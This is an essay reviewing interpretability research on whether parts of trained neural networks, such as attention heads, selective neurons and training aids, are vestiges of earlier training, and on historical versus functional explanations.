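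Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a case in which one attention head seems to take over from another, which they call "passing the baton". They tested how Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous words, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word, and calculated how much of the variation in human judgments of relatedness these distances explained. In Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, two heads in the third layer attended strongly from the noun to the word before it. They set these heads' query and key matrices to zero at successive checkpoints, and found that disabling one head did more harm early in training, while disabling the other did more harm later.

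The earlier head is a good candidate for a vestige, but it may still be useful. When the researchers inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the later head attended mainly to "of", while the earlier head still attended to "friendly". They had no human judgments for these sentences, so they didn't test whether disabling the earlier head made the model worse on them. They also measured performance by agreement with human judgments, which isn't the same as measuring the head's contribution to the training loss.

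In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, disabling six selected heads had an effect about 30 times smaller than in the 14-million-weight model, and no detectable effect on the best-performing layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that many heads overlap in function. This is plausible, but the result would look the same if the six heads were unimportant. Disabling larger groups of heads could distinguish the two explanations.

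Some metrics can also miss the damage an ablation does. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) ablated nine heads in the first four layers of Pythia-1B on 2,000 passages of natural text. The loss rose only from 5.96 to 6.01, but accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, and the correct token's average logit fell from 12.19 to 9.19. Xu infers that later layers partly reconstruct what the nine heads provided.

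The fall in the logit is weaker evidence for reconstruction than it seems, because the loss depends on the correct token's logit relative to the others. If the correct logit falls by 3 and the loss barely changes, the other logits must have fallen by nearly as much overall, and a shift common to all logits doesn't affect the predictions. The drop in accuracy does show that the heads matter, so a researcher who looked only at the loss could have wrongly concluded that they were unused.

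### Class-selective neurons in image networks

The most explicit claim to have found vestiges comes from Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the photographs of ImageNet. Many of its neurons respond more strongly to one class of image than to the rest. The researchers measured this with the index

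SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a neuron's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest is its average response to all the others. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.9 for goldfish and 0.3 for everything else has an index of 0.5.

ResNet-50 has four successive modules after its first few layers. Average selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. In the first three, it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, but it stayed high in the last.

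At different epochs, the researchers ablated growing numbers of neurons, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, the ablations reduced accuracy more in early epochs than in later ones, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. The trend was less clear in the second module. In the last module, selective neurons mattered more than random ones throughout training, as expected so close to the output.

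At every epoch, however, ablating random neurons in the first three modules did more damage than ablating selective ones. The selective neurons may therefore have contributed more early in training than later, but even then they mattered less than typical neurons.

The better evidence comes from interventions during training. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos had introduced a method in 2020 for controlling selectivity by changing the training loss to

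loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

so that a negative α penalizes selectivity. They found that networks could do without much of their selectivity at little cost in accuracy, but that penalties stronger than about −1 to −5 did serious harm. They almost always applied the penalty throughout training. Both later worked with Ranadive and colleagues, who varied when it began.

With α = −20 in the first three modules, a penalty on selectivity that began at epoch 0 lowered accuracy for as long as it stayed on. Penalties that began at epoch 1 or epoch 5 made almost no difference, so the sensitive period was the first epoch. This is what we would expect if selectivity helps at the start of training and becomes dispensable later.

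A strong penalty on a network with random weights could also damage learning for reasons unrelated to the missing selectivity. In the first few epochs, the penalized networks predicted some classes too often, and so did networks that the researchers had pushed to become more selective. Networks also recovered slowly, over more than 20 epochs, if the researchers removed the penalty after the first few. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property of the neurons would show how much of the damage was specific to selectivity.

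It is also unclear whether the neurons that are selective at epoch 90 are the ones that were selective at epoch 1, because Ranadive and colleagues report averages over whole modules. Weight decay makes it unlikely that the early neurons' weights would survive without gradient updates to maintain them. With their learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9, a weight with no gradient shrinks by about 0.01 percent per step. An epoch has about 5,000 steps, so less than 1 percent of the weight would remain after ten epochs at that learning rate.

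A neuron's selectivity index is a ratio, so it stays practically the same even if all of the neuron's responses shrink to a hundredth of their old size. The selective neurons in the finished network could therefore be weakly responding remnants of early training, or the gradient could still be maintaining them because they are useful. Measuring the size of their outputs would help distinguish these possibilities. For now, the experiments support the claim that early selectivity temporarily aids training better than the claim that any particular neuron is vestigial.

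### Syntactic attention in BERT

Some attention heads in BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, attend mainly to a word's grammatical partners, such as a noun's adjective or a verb's object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) asked in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* whether the model needs this structure. One possibility they raised is that the structure forms early and becomes vestigial, but is by then so entangled with parts that create and cancel information that removing it still does damage. In that case, ablating it in the finished model would wrongly suggest that it is useful.

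In the ordinary runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly at about 20,000 steps, as the loss began to drop steeply. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, rose soon afterwards. But across random seeds, models with more syntactic attention did not score higher on BLiMP.

The researchers then changed the training loss to penalize or reward attention between grammatically connected words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

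| Syntactic attention during training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Permanently suppressing syntactic attention raised the loss and lowered grammatical accuracy, so this attention mattered for learning. Brief suppression slightly improved the loss, although the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think suppression lets the model develop another strategy that syntactic attention would otherwise crowd out. This strategy emerged at about 6,000 steps, and models did worst when the researchers ended suppression during that transition. When they ended it much later, the usual spike in syntactic attention never appeared.

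The penalty is imprecise because it discourages every head from attending to grammatically connected words, whatever the head does with them. Many of these words are also neighbours in the sentence, so the model lost some nearby context as well as a grammatical mechanism.

The results don't support calling syntactic attention a vestige. Class selectivity was important in the first epoch and dispensable afterwards, whereas models could do without syntactic attention for 3,000 steps but not for the whole run. The experiment doesn't directly test whether the finished model still uses it. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning specialized heads of this kind damaged a trained model more than pruning other heads, so syntactic attention probably develops early and remains in use.

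### Attention patterns without a measured role

A head with a clear attention pattern but no effect on the output is an obvious candidate vestige. Xu found such heads by taking those that attend to the previous token in the finished Pythia-1B and examining them at earlier checkpoints. By step 512 of 143,000, they already attended to the previous token 74 times as much as to a random position, well above Xu's threshold of 30 for classifying a head. Yet ablating them did not reduce accuracy, and the loss was lower than after ablating the same number of random heads.

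These heads don't meet the definition because nobody has shown that they contributed before step 512. Their timing suggests that they formed before they had a use, since Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads, which need previous-token heads, appear in Pythia models at about step 1,000. It is unclear how training produced the pattern, because gradient updates don't take future usefulness into account. The heads might have helped on inputs outside the test, or the pattern might have been a side effect of some other change.

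Xu also found the opposite. In OLMo-1B at step 1,000, ablating the heads that would later attend to the first token of the text lowered accuracy significantly, although they did not yet favour that token. A head's attention pattern is therefore poor evidence for or against its having a particular function. However, Xu used only five random sets of heads for each test, too few to estimate precisely how much the effects of ablating random heads vary.

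Novelty heads are more puzzling. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which should continue with "risk". Novelty heads attend mainly to the word that occurs only once, which is also where people tend to look. In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, the researchers removed heads in order of how closely they fitted this profile. With 30 percent of all heads removed this way, accuracy averaged 14 percentage points higher than after removing the same number at random.

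Pinier and colleagues tracked a fixed set of these heads across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The heads' attention pattern became more pronounced during training. Their tendency to copy tokens and their estimated contribution to predicting repeated sequences also rose, but both stayed below the researchers' thresholds. Removing the 32 most novelty-like heads from the finished model lowered accuracy only from 42.5 to 39.5 percent.

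The heads' contribution doesn't decline over training, so the evidence doesn't support calling them vestigial. Pinier and colleagues suggest that novelty attention may be a spandrel, since every head has to direct its attention somewhere even if its output hardly matters. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the heads attend more to unusual words, and that their experiments don't establish where the pattern came from.

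Another of their results suggests that some novelty heads do useful work, so not all of them are by-products. In Llama-3.1-70B, they removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same middle layers as a group of 130 heads that attend to repeated words. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, compared with 5.5 when they removed the repeated-word heads. Removing the 800 heads with the most novelty-like attention had lowered accuracy by only 8 points. The random heads in the main comparison came from all layers, so removing novelty heads may have seemed harmless partly because of the layers they occupy.

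### Ghost heads and changes of objective

Parts of a network that served an old objective could lose their use when a new stage of training rewards different behaviour. *Ghost Heads Across Training* therefore looks like a promising place to find vestiges. It follows OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning, using two versions of activation patching on arithmetic and mathematical word problems. One version measures the effect on the model's top-ranked answer, and the other measures the effect on the whole distribution of possible answers. Patching certain heads, called "ghost heads", strongly restores the top answer but has almost no effect on the distribution.

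The measures could disagree when two answers are nearly tied. If one has a probability of 41 percent and the other 40 percent, a ghost head that moves two percentage points from the first to the second changes the top answer but barely changes the distribution.

Ghost heads are most common when the training objective changes, although the change to reinforcement learning did not bring them back. They decline within each stage, but this doesn't necessarily mean that training is removing outdated parts. The disagreement between the two measures doesn't show that ghost heads influenced the distribution before the objective changed. A head may also stop being a ghost because it has gained an influence on the distribution, which would make it more useful.

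### Semantic geometry that fades from the last layer

Sometimes the suspected remnant is an arrangement of a network's internal vectors rather than a head or a neuron. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three invented languages. In the simplest, each input consists of an identification number, a shade and a shape. For example, the correct output for an input with "dark red" and "small circle" is "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight possible labels. The network is not told that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

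Early in training, the last layer's vectors nevertheless reflected these similarities. By the end, the larger networks had moved towards placing all eight labels equally far apart. Theory predicts this outcome, known as neural collapse, when every input has exactly one label and all labels are equally common.

A simplified model that adds up one vector for each feature of the input shows why the similarities appear. A training step on one red circle changes the vector for "red", and this moves every other red input too. With 100 inputs per label, and if the network starts without a preference for any label, the first step moves a red circle's vector towards the output directions of the labels in these proportions:

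| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Red circle | 201 |
| Any label that shares its colour or its shape | 100 |
| Any other label | 0 |

The early grouping is thus partly a side effect of the features that inputs share. In the simplified model, the grouping disappears later only if each vector is normalized to a fixed length; otherwise, it remains even after training has converged.

In the transformers trained on colours and shapes, the semantic grouping could stay visible in the early and middle layers after it had faded from the last layer. Results for the other two languages were mixed, and the upper layers often showed both the semantic grouping and the label-based arrangement.

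The surviving structure in the middle layers may still have a use, even if it looks like a remnant. To produce "red circle", the network must work out both the colour and the shape, and its middle layers may represent them separately before the last layer combines them. Zhao and colleagues did not ablate this structure. If removing the colour information from a middle layer made the final labels wrong, the grouping there would still have a function, even though it no longer appears in the last layer.

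### Training aids and how they are withdrawn

Researchers can test whether a network needs a suspected vestige by retraining the network without it. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result can depend on how they remove it.

They trained two-layer transformers with about 35,000 weights to recall which value belonged to a given key earlier in the input. To help the networks, they added a bias to the attention scores:

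score = (query · key) / √d + g · B

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, B is a learned table of preferences for tokens at particular distances, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. (A second bias, based on the tokens' content, had almost no effect.) With the gate at zero, the aid is absent. In every experiment the network had the same architecture, and only the history of the gate differed:

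| History of the gate | Accuracy with the gate at zero |
|---|---|
| Zero from the start | 9.1% |
| Open throughout, closed only for the test | 9.5% |
| Open throughout, then 2,550 more steps at zero | 17.8% |
| Closed at once at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Closed at once at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Closed gradually between steps 600 and 1,050 | 73.4% |

The network that always had the aid reached 77.2 percent with it, and a network trained on the gradual schedule did almost as well without it. A researcher who only ablated the aid in the first network, or retrained without it from the start, would wrongly conclude that the task requires it. In the three traced runs, the heads that retrieve the answer became important only after the gate had closed, at about step 1,200, and they were different heads in different runs.

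Yang and colleagues explain this by analogy with following a path. If the gate closes slowly, the best weights change little from one setting to the next, and training can follow them. A sudden closure leaves the network far from any good solution, and the gradient there may not lead to one. Their calculation assumes that the best weights form a continuous path, which they did not prove for these networks.

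The same benefit appeared in a second retrieval task, but not in linear regression, which networks learned nearly as well with the gate at zero from the start. All the models were tiny, with at most about 265,000 weights. Still, the results show that damage after an abrupt removal may reflect how a network was trained rather than what its task requires. The dependence of context-constrained in-weights learning on the first layer needs a similar test, in which researchers gradually fade out that layer's contribution during training.

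Of all the candidates, the table B in this experiment comes closest to the definition of a vestige. It formed because it helped the network retrieve values, and it remains in the network after the gate closes. Its contribution is then multiplied by zero, so it receives no gradient, and by the formula for weight decay at least 97 percent of it should survive the last 2,550 steps. When Yang and colleagues reopened the gate in the larger version of the network, accuracy fell from 73.1 to 43.2 percent, so the old table no longer fitted the circuit it had helped to build. But the researchers made the table obsolete by closing the gate, whereas in ordinary training gradient descent would have to make a part obsolete.

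## Does history explain a left-over part better than present function?

In the attention-gate experiment, the researchers knew why the table of preferences remained in the finished network, because they had closed the gate themselves. Researchers usually have no such record. When they find a part with no obvious use, they must decide whether to explain it by something it did earlier in training or keep looking for something it does now.

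### Saphra's case for looking at training

Naomi Saphra has argued at greatest length for historical explanation. She told Quanta Magazine that most of her colleagues try to work out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way, and that the answer lies in its training. In an essay in The Gradient, she compares some features of a network to the human tailbone, which lost its original function. She writes that other features may be side effects, and some may have mattered only because a later structure needed them to develop, as a complex eye needs simpler light sensing first. She expects vestiges partly because language models change so much during training, predicting from short runs of words early on and showing linguistic patterns only later.

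Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* takes its main example from the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose egg markings differ from one female to the next. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Some of the evidence that later supported him is historical. When birds that suffer from such parasites spread to islands without them, the intricate markings gradually disappear over generations. Until then, the island birds have markings but no parasite to guard against, so their ancestors' situation explains the markings better than their own does.

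Saphra uses the same reasoning to question ablation. Suppose BERT's syntactic heads formed early and the model later developed a better method that doesn't rely on them. Other parts may have adapted to the heads' outputs, for example by cancelling them. Removing the heads could then make the model worse, even though they no longer helped, because those parts would still be cancelling outputs that are gone. Ablation also puts a network into states that didn't occur in training, where, as Saphra points out in The Gradient, it may behave erratically whether or not the removed part mattered.

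This argument can make a claim of vestigiality impossible to test by ablation, because a harmless ablation supports the claim and a harmful one is taken to show only that other parts have adapted to the removed part. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing the part gradually, or by training the network briefly after the removal so that the other parts can readjust. If performance recovered quickly, that would suggest the other parts had only adapted to the part's presence. But the training might also have rebuilt the part's function elsewhere, so this check needs supporting evidence from earlier checkpoints.

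Saphra doesn't think every claim requires a history, since people could see that hearts pump blood long before anyone knew about evolution. Her work on syntactic attention also shows that studying training can provide evidence against a claim that a mechanism is vestigial.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) generalize the criticism in *Position*, which Saphra co-wrote. They argue that most work on circuits describes what a model computes but neglects the "ultimate cause" of the structures it finds. They cite class-selective neurons in image networks as a vestige of early training, a stronger claim than the experiments on those neurons support.

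### The argument in four premises

Saphra does not set her reasoning out as a formal argument. For a part P that once did F, it can take this form:

1. P formed because it did F.
2. P no longer helps by doing F.
3. No other contribution that P makes now accounts for its form.
4. Networks that reach the same final behaviour by another route, without a stage in which P does F, lack P.

So P is there because of what it did in that earlier stage.

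The premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it, because some unknown difference between the routes might also produce P. The premises need different kinds of evidence. For the first, researchers have to find a checkpoint at which P was doing F, then retrain the network with F blocked and see whether P still forms.

### Contributions that a test can miss

Ji and colleagues followed three heads in the same layer of a Pythia model and found that two of them stopped helping with a task. One of the two contributed early and the other was prominent at step 3,000, while the third head still contributed positively at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the two earlier heads improved the model's performance on the task. This is good evidence that they had lost their old role, but it covers only one task. They would still have had a present function if the gradient was maintaining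 them because they helped with other text.

A whole circuit can also become less important. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how much OLMo-2-1B depends on its circuit for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. The figure stayed between 50 and 70 percent from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, then fell to between 9 and 13 percent after another 51 billion tokens of selected data with a falling learning rate. Weight decay removes little in such a short stage, so any parts that lost their role then would remain almost intact. But the drop could also mean that the final stage created backups, in which case the old parts might still do the same work.

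A part can also seem useless on familiar inputs but determine how the network behaves on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, the acceptable strings were properly nested, like "(())", and the unacceptable ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The researchers tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "())(". Most networks followed one of the two rules, but a small group accepted any such string that began with an opening bracket.

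That shortcut fails on half of the unacceptable training strings, yet these networks classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a vestigial circuit, which the network learned to suppress only on the kinds of strings it was trained on. Their evidence is that every network in the group had one layer and was trained without weight decay, and that other one-layer networks often went through a similar phase before they settled on counting.

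However, the circuit might be a remnant of an earlier stage and still have a present function on the training data. A network that requires a string to have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and to start with an opening bracket would get every training string right, and it would classify the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket. The check on the first bracket would still help to reject half of the unacceptable training strings. Ablating this check and measuring the training loss, not just accuracy, would help to decide between the two accounts.

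Li and colleagues also forced all the attention heads to spread their attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar strings rose substantially in some networks and fell substantially in others. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Anyone who claims that a part no longer contributes therefore has to specify for which inputs.

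### Parts that the gradient maintains

A defender of present function can object that, in a fully converged network with an L2 penalty, every part with nonzero weights lowers the training loss at least slightly. The third premise would then seem false for every surviving part. This objection is weak for models trained with very little weight decay, such as Pythia-1B, but stronger for OLMo-2-1B.

Even where it applies, the objection explains only why training keeps a part at its present size. It does not explain why the part has this form when another would have served as well. Suppose a network's output is u·v, the target is 1, and training minimises

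(uv − 1)² + 0.05 · (u² + v²)

The total is lowest at two points, where u and v are both about 0.975 or both about −0.975. At either point the gradient of the error balances the penalty, so both weights are contributing. Their contribution is the same at both points, so it can't explain why a particular network has positive weights, but the starting weights can. Gradient descent with small steps will not move from the positive pair to the negative pair, because u or v would have to pass through zero, where the total is at least 1, compared with 0.0975 at the lowest points.

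Reversing two signs is a trivial difference in form, but the same reasoning applies when the alternatives are, for example, one layer and two. The reply works only if some alternative performs equally well. If the existing form performs better than any other, its present advantage may be enough to explain it.

Weight decay can also provide evidence that a part is not vestigial. Li and colleagues found heads that track whether brackets are properly nested but make some networks worse at applying the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. These heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay, so the researchers rejected the idea that the heads were vestigial. They suggest that the heads are spandrels of learning the nesting rule or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Their reasoning is strong evidence against an idle remnant but weaker evidence against a part that training built for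 one purpose and now maintains for another, because weight decay would spare that part too.

### Other routes to the same behaviour

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because few studies retrain a network along a different route. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, did so with pairs of small image networks. The networks in each pair started from the same weights, but one learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same images in the same sequence.

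In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and both were at least 97 percent. Mutlu scored the remaining difference between their internal representations as one minus the average similarity of two layers, so identical representations score 0. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. In five pairs that continued the shared training for 50,000 steps, the score rose from 0.153 after 10,000 steps to 0.190 at the end.

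Early training can therefore have a lasting effect, at least in small networks trained without weight decay. The activation function, ReLU, may be part of the reason. It outputs zero for all negative inputs, so a neuron receives no gradient from images that make its input negative, and some neurons may have kept what they learned earlier. Mutlu compared ReLU with a version that always passes some gradient, using a slightly lower learning rate for both. After 50,000 steps, the score was 0.115 with that version and 0.155 with ReLU. It was lower in all five pairs, but with so few pairs the result is only suggestive.

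However, these networks did not behave quite the same. At 50,000 steps they misclassified 1.52 and 1.68 percent of the test images on average, and they disagreed on 2.93 percent. If they had misclassified no images in common, they would have disagreed on 3.20 percent, so most of their errors were on different images. Mutlu also measured the overall arrangement of the representations, which doesn't identify a part that one network has and the other lacks. Comparing pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the early images in a different sequence would show how much of the score depends on what the networks learned first.

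*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose behaviour matches more closely. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows its output for every possible input. One network, which produces a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, an evolutionary search without a fixed target in which networks grow by adding to structures they already have. The researchers used gradient descent to train another network to produce the same picture. The two networks had very different internal organisation. The evolved network largely kept separate features of the picture separate, while the trained one split and mixed them. This shows that final behaviour doesn't determine internal structure. But the two search methods differ in so many ways that the difference in structure can't be attributed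 to one earlier stage.

Runs with the same training data differ if they start from different random weights, so comparing one network that has P with one that lacks it proves little. Suppose P appears in 18 of 20 ordinary runs. The stage in question probably matters if P appears in only 3 of 20 runs that skip it, but makes little difference if P appears in 17 of them. Researchers would also have to look for P by what it does, because Tigges and colleagues found that different heads can carry out the same algorithm.

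Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, reports that the outputs of Pythia models with different starting weights first become more alike, then diverge, and later, mainly in the larger models, become more alike again. Comparing the behaviour of larger models may therefore take fewer reruns, although models with similar outputs may still have different parts. Researchers rarely have more than one training run of these larger models.

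Such a comparison is also ambiguous. Biderman and colleagues discuss this ambiguity for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. Some methods estimate what would happen in new runs with reshuffled data, and others estimate how much each example contributed to one particular model in the run that actually took place. A part could exist because of F in the run under study but form for another reason in a run where F is blocked. The fourth premise, that P would not exist without the stage in which it did F, would then be false, but the historical claim about the original run could still be true.

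### Questions about origin and questions about use

History and present function may not be competing explanations. As Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) recount in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued in 1961 that biologists ask about two kinds of cause. A proximate cause of bird migration is an immediate influence, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in the bird's brain. An ultimate cause is historical, usually natural selection, and explains why the species migrates at all. Mayr thought many disputes about the "cause" of a trait arose because one side meant the proximate cause and the other meant the ultimate one.

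In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it helps the animal survive, how it develops during the animal's life, and how it evolved. Ablation and patching address the mechanism and present benefit of a part of a network. Because training is a network's only history, the questions about development and evolution become the same question.

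Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends abandoning the term "ultimate cause" because biologists use it for both a trait's historical cause and its adaptive function. That ambiguity is especially unhelpful with vestiges, which have a historical cause but have lost the associated function. *Ernst Mayr's 'ultimate/proximate' distinction reconsidered and reconstructed* (2003) criticises Mayr's arguments but keeps a version of the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, recast as one between dynamical and statistical explanations.

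Separating how a part formed from what it does now resolves some disagreements about networks. "This head formed because it copied names" and "this head now attends to the first token" can both be true. Historical and functional explanations compete when both are meant to explain the same fact, such as why the part still exists or why it has one form when a different one would work equally well. The part might still exist because nothing has removed it or because the gradient maintains it. To test which, researchers can cut off the part's output and continue training with the usual weight decay. If the part then shrinks much faster than before, its present contribution had been maintaining it.

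Sometimes, however, a part has a present use only because of how the rest of the network developed around it. Laland and colleagues object that Mayr's scheme suits bird migration, where the seasons don't respond to the birds, but not cases in which cause and effect run both ways. The peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred it, and their preference evolved along with the tail. Parts of a network influence one another's training similarly. One part's output affects the gradients of the parts that receive it, those parts come to rely on it, and their reliance then maintains the original part. Saphra's entangled heads would be an example.

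### The first layer that the task doesn't require

The left-over part can also be a dependence between layers rather than a head, as in the two-layer network that moved from in-context learning (ICL) to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The finished network's second layer needs input from the first, although a one-layer network learns CIWL equally well.

The second layer used the first layer's output during the ICL stage, but this doesn't show that the dependence formed because it helped with ICL. CIWL was already developing while ICL dominated, and *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* stresses that a strategy which becomes dominant later can influence one that appears earlier. The two layers may have begun to work together partly because this also helped with CIWL.

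The first-layer heads no longer record the previous item, so their old contribution has clearly ended. The network still depends on the first layer, possibly because that layer now turns labels into typical drawings. This would explain why removing the first layer does damage, but not why the network uses this method when a simpler one works for a one-layer network.

Accuracy falls close to chance when researchers remove the first layer's contribution from the second layer's keys or values, but only from 98.7 to 95.4 percent when they remove it from the queries. The researchers asked whether the two strategies share parts because induction circuits also combine information from the first layer in their keys and values. This resemblance is consistent with an inheritance from ICL, but it is weak evidence for one, because any method that changes the labels and leaves the query alone would produce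 the same pattern.

The control runs show that a network can reach CIWL without ICL, and that a second layer able to support ICL can also form without ICL. They don't show whether the second layer of such a network needs the first, because the researchers don't report removing the first layer's contribution there. The one-layer network can't show this either, since it has no earlier layer.

In the standard run, removing the first layer's contribution to the keys lowers performance by 41.2 percentage points. If the drop were about as large in the run with ICL blocked, earlier ICL would not explain the dependence on the first layer. If the drop were 28.7 points, the ICL stage would account for at most about 30 percent of the effect, assuming that the block itself made no difference. But the block restricts what the first layer can learn, so researchers should repeat the measurement in the network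 trained only on CIWL data, which had no such restriction, using several sets of starting weights.

If the dependence appeared in all these networks, it would come from training two layers together. That explanation would still be historical in a broad sense, but the dependence would not be a vestige of in-context learning.

### Choosing between two descriptions of the same network

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one use of training histories is to choose between competing explanations. The finished CIWL network has at least two plausible descriptions. In the shorter one, the network finds the label it has memorized for the query and copies it. The longer one adds an earlier step, in which the first layer turns the labels into typical drawings so that the second layer can compare them with the query. Both descriptions predict the same answers on ordinary inputs, so those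 answers can't be used to choose between them.

If the control runs showed that networks without an ICL stage learn CIWL without this extra step, researchers would have a reason to leave the step out of a general account of how networks solve the task. Biderman and colleagues argue that a scientific description should capture what stays the same across training runs, and the step would depend on whether a network had gone through an ICL stage. If the controls also had the step, it would belong in the account of how two-layer networks perform CIWL, even though one-layer networks don't need it.

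Anyone predicting the effect of an ablation has to include the step in either case. Someone who relied on the shorter description would expect the network to keep nearly all its accuracy without the first layer's input to the keys, and would be badly wrong. Similarly, a description of the algorithm can omit the invented head and MLP because they cancel each other, but a researcher has to consider both to predict what happens when only the head is ablated.

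Predicting how a network handles unfamiliar inputs may also require the omitted part. If Li and colleagues are right about their bracket networks, an account based on the training strings could leave out the old shortcut and still describe every answer on those strings correctly. It would fail on strings like "())(", where the shortcut decides the answer.
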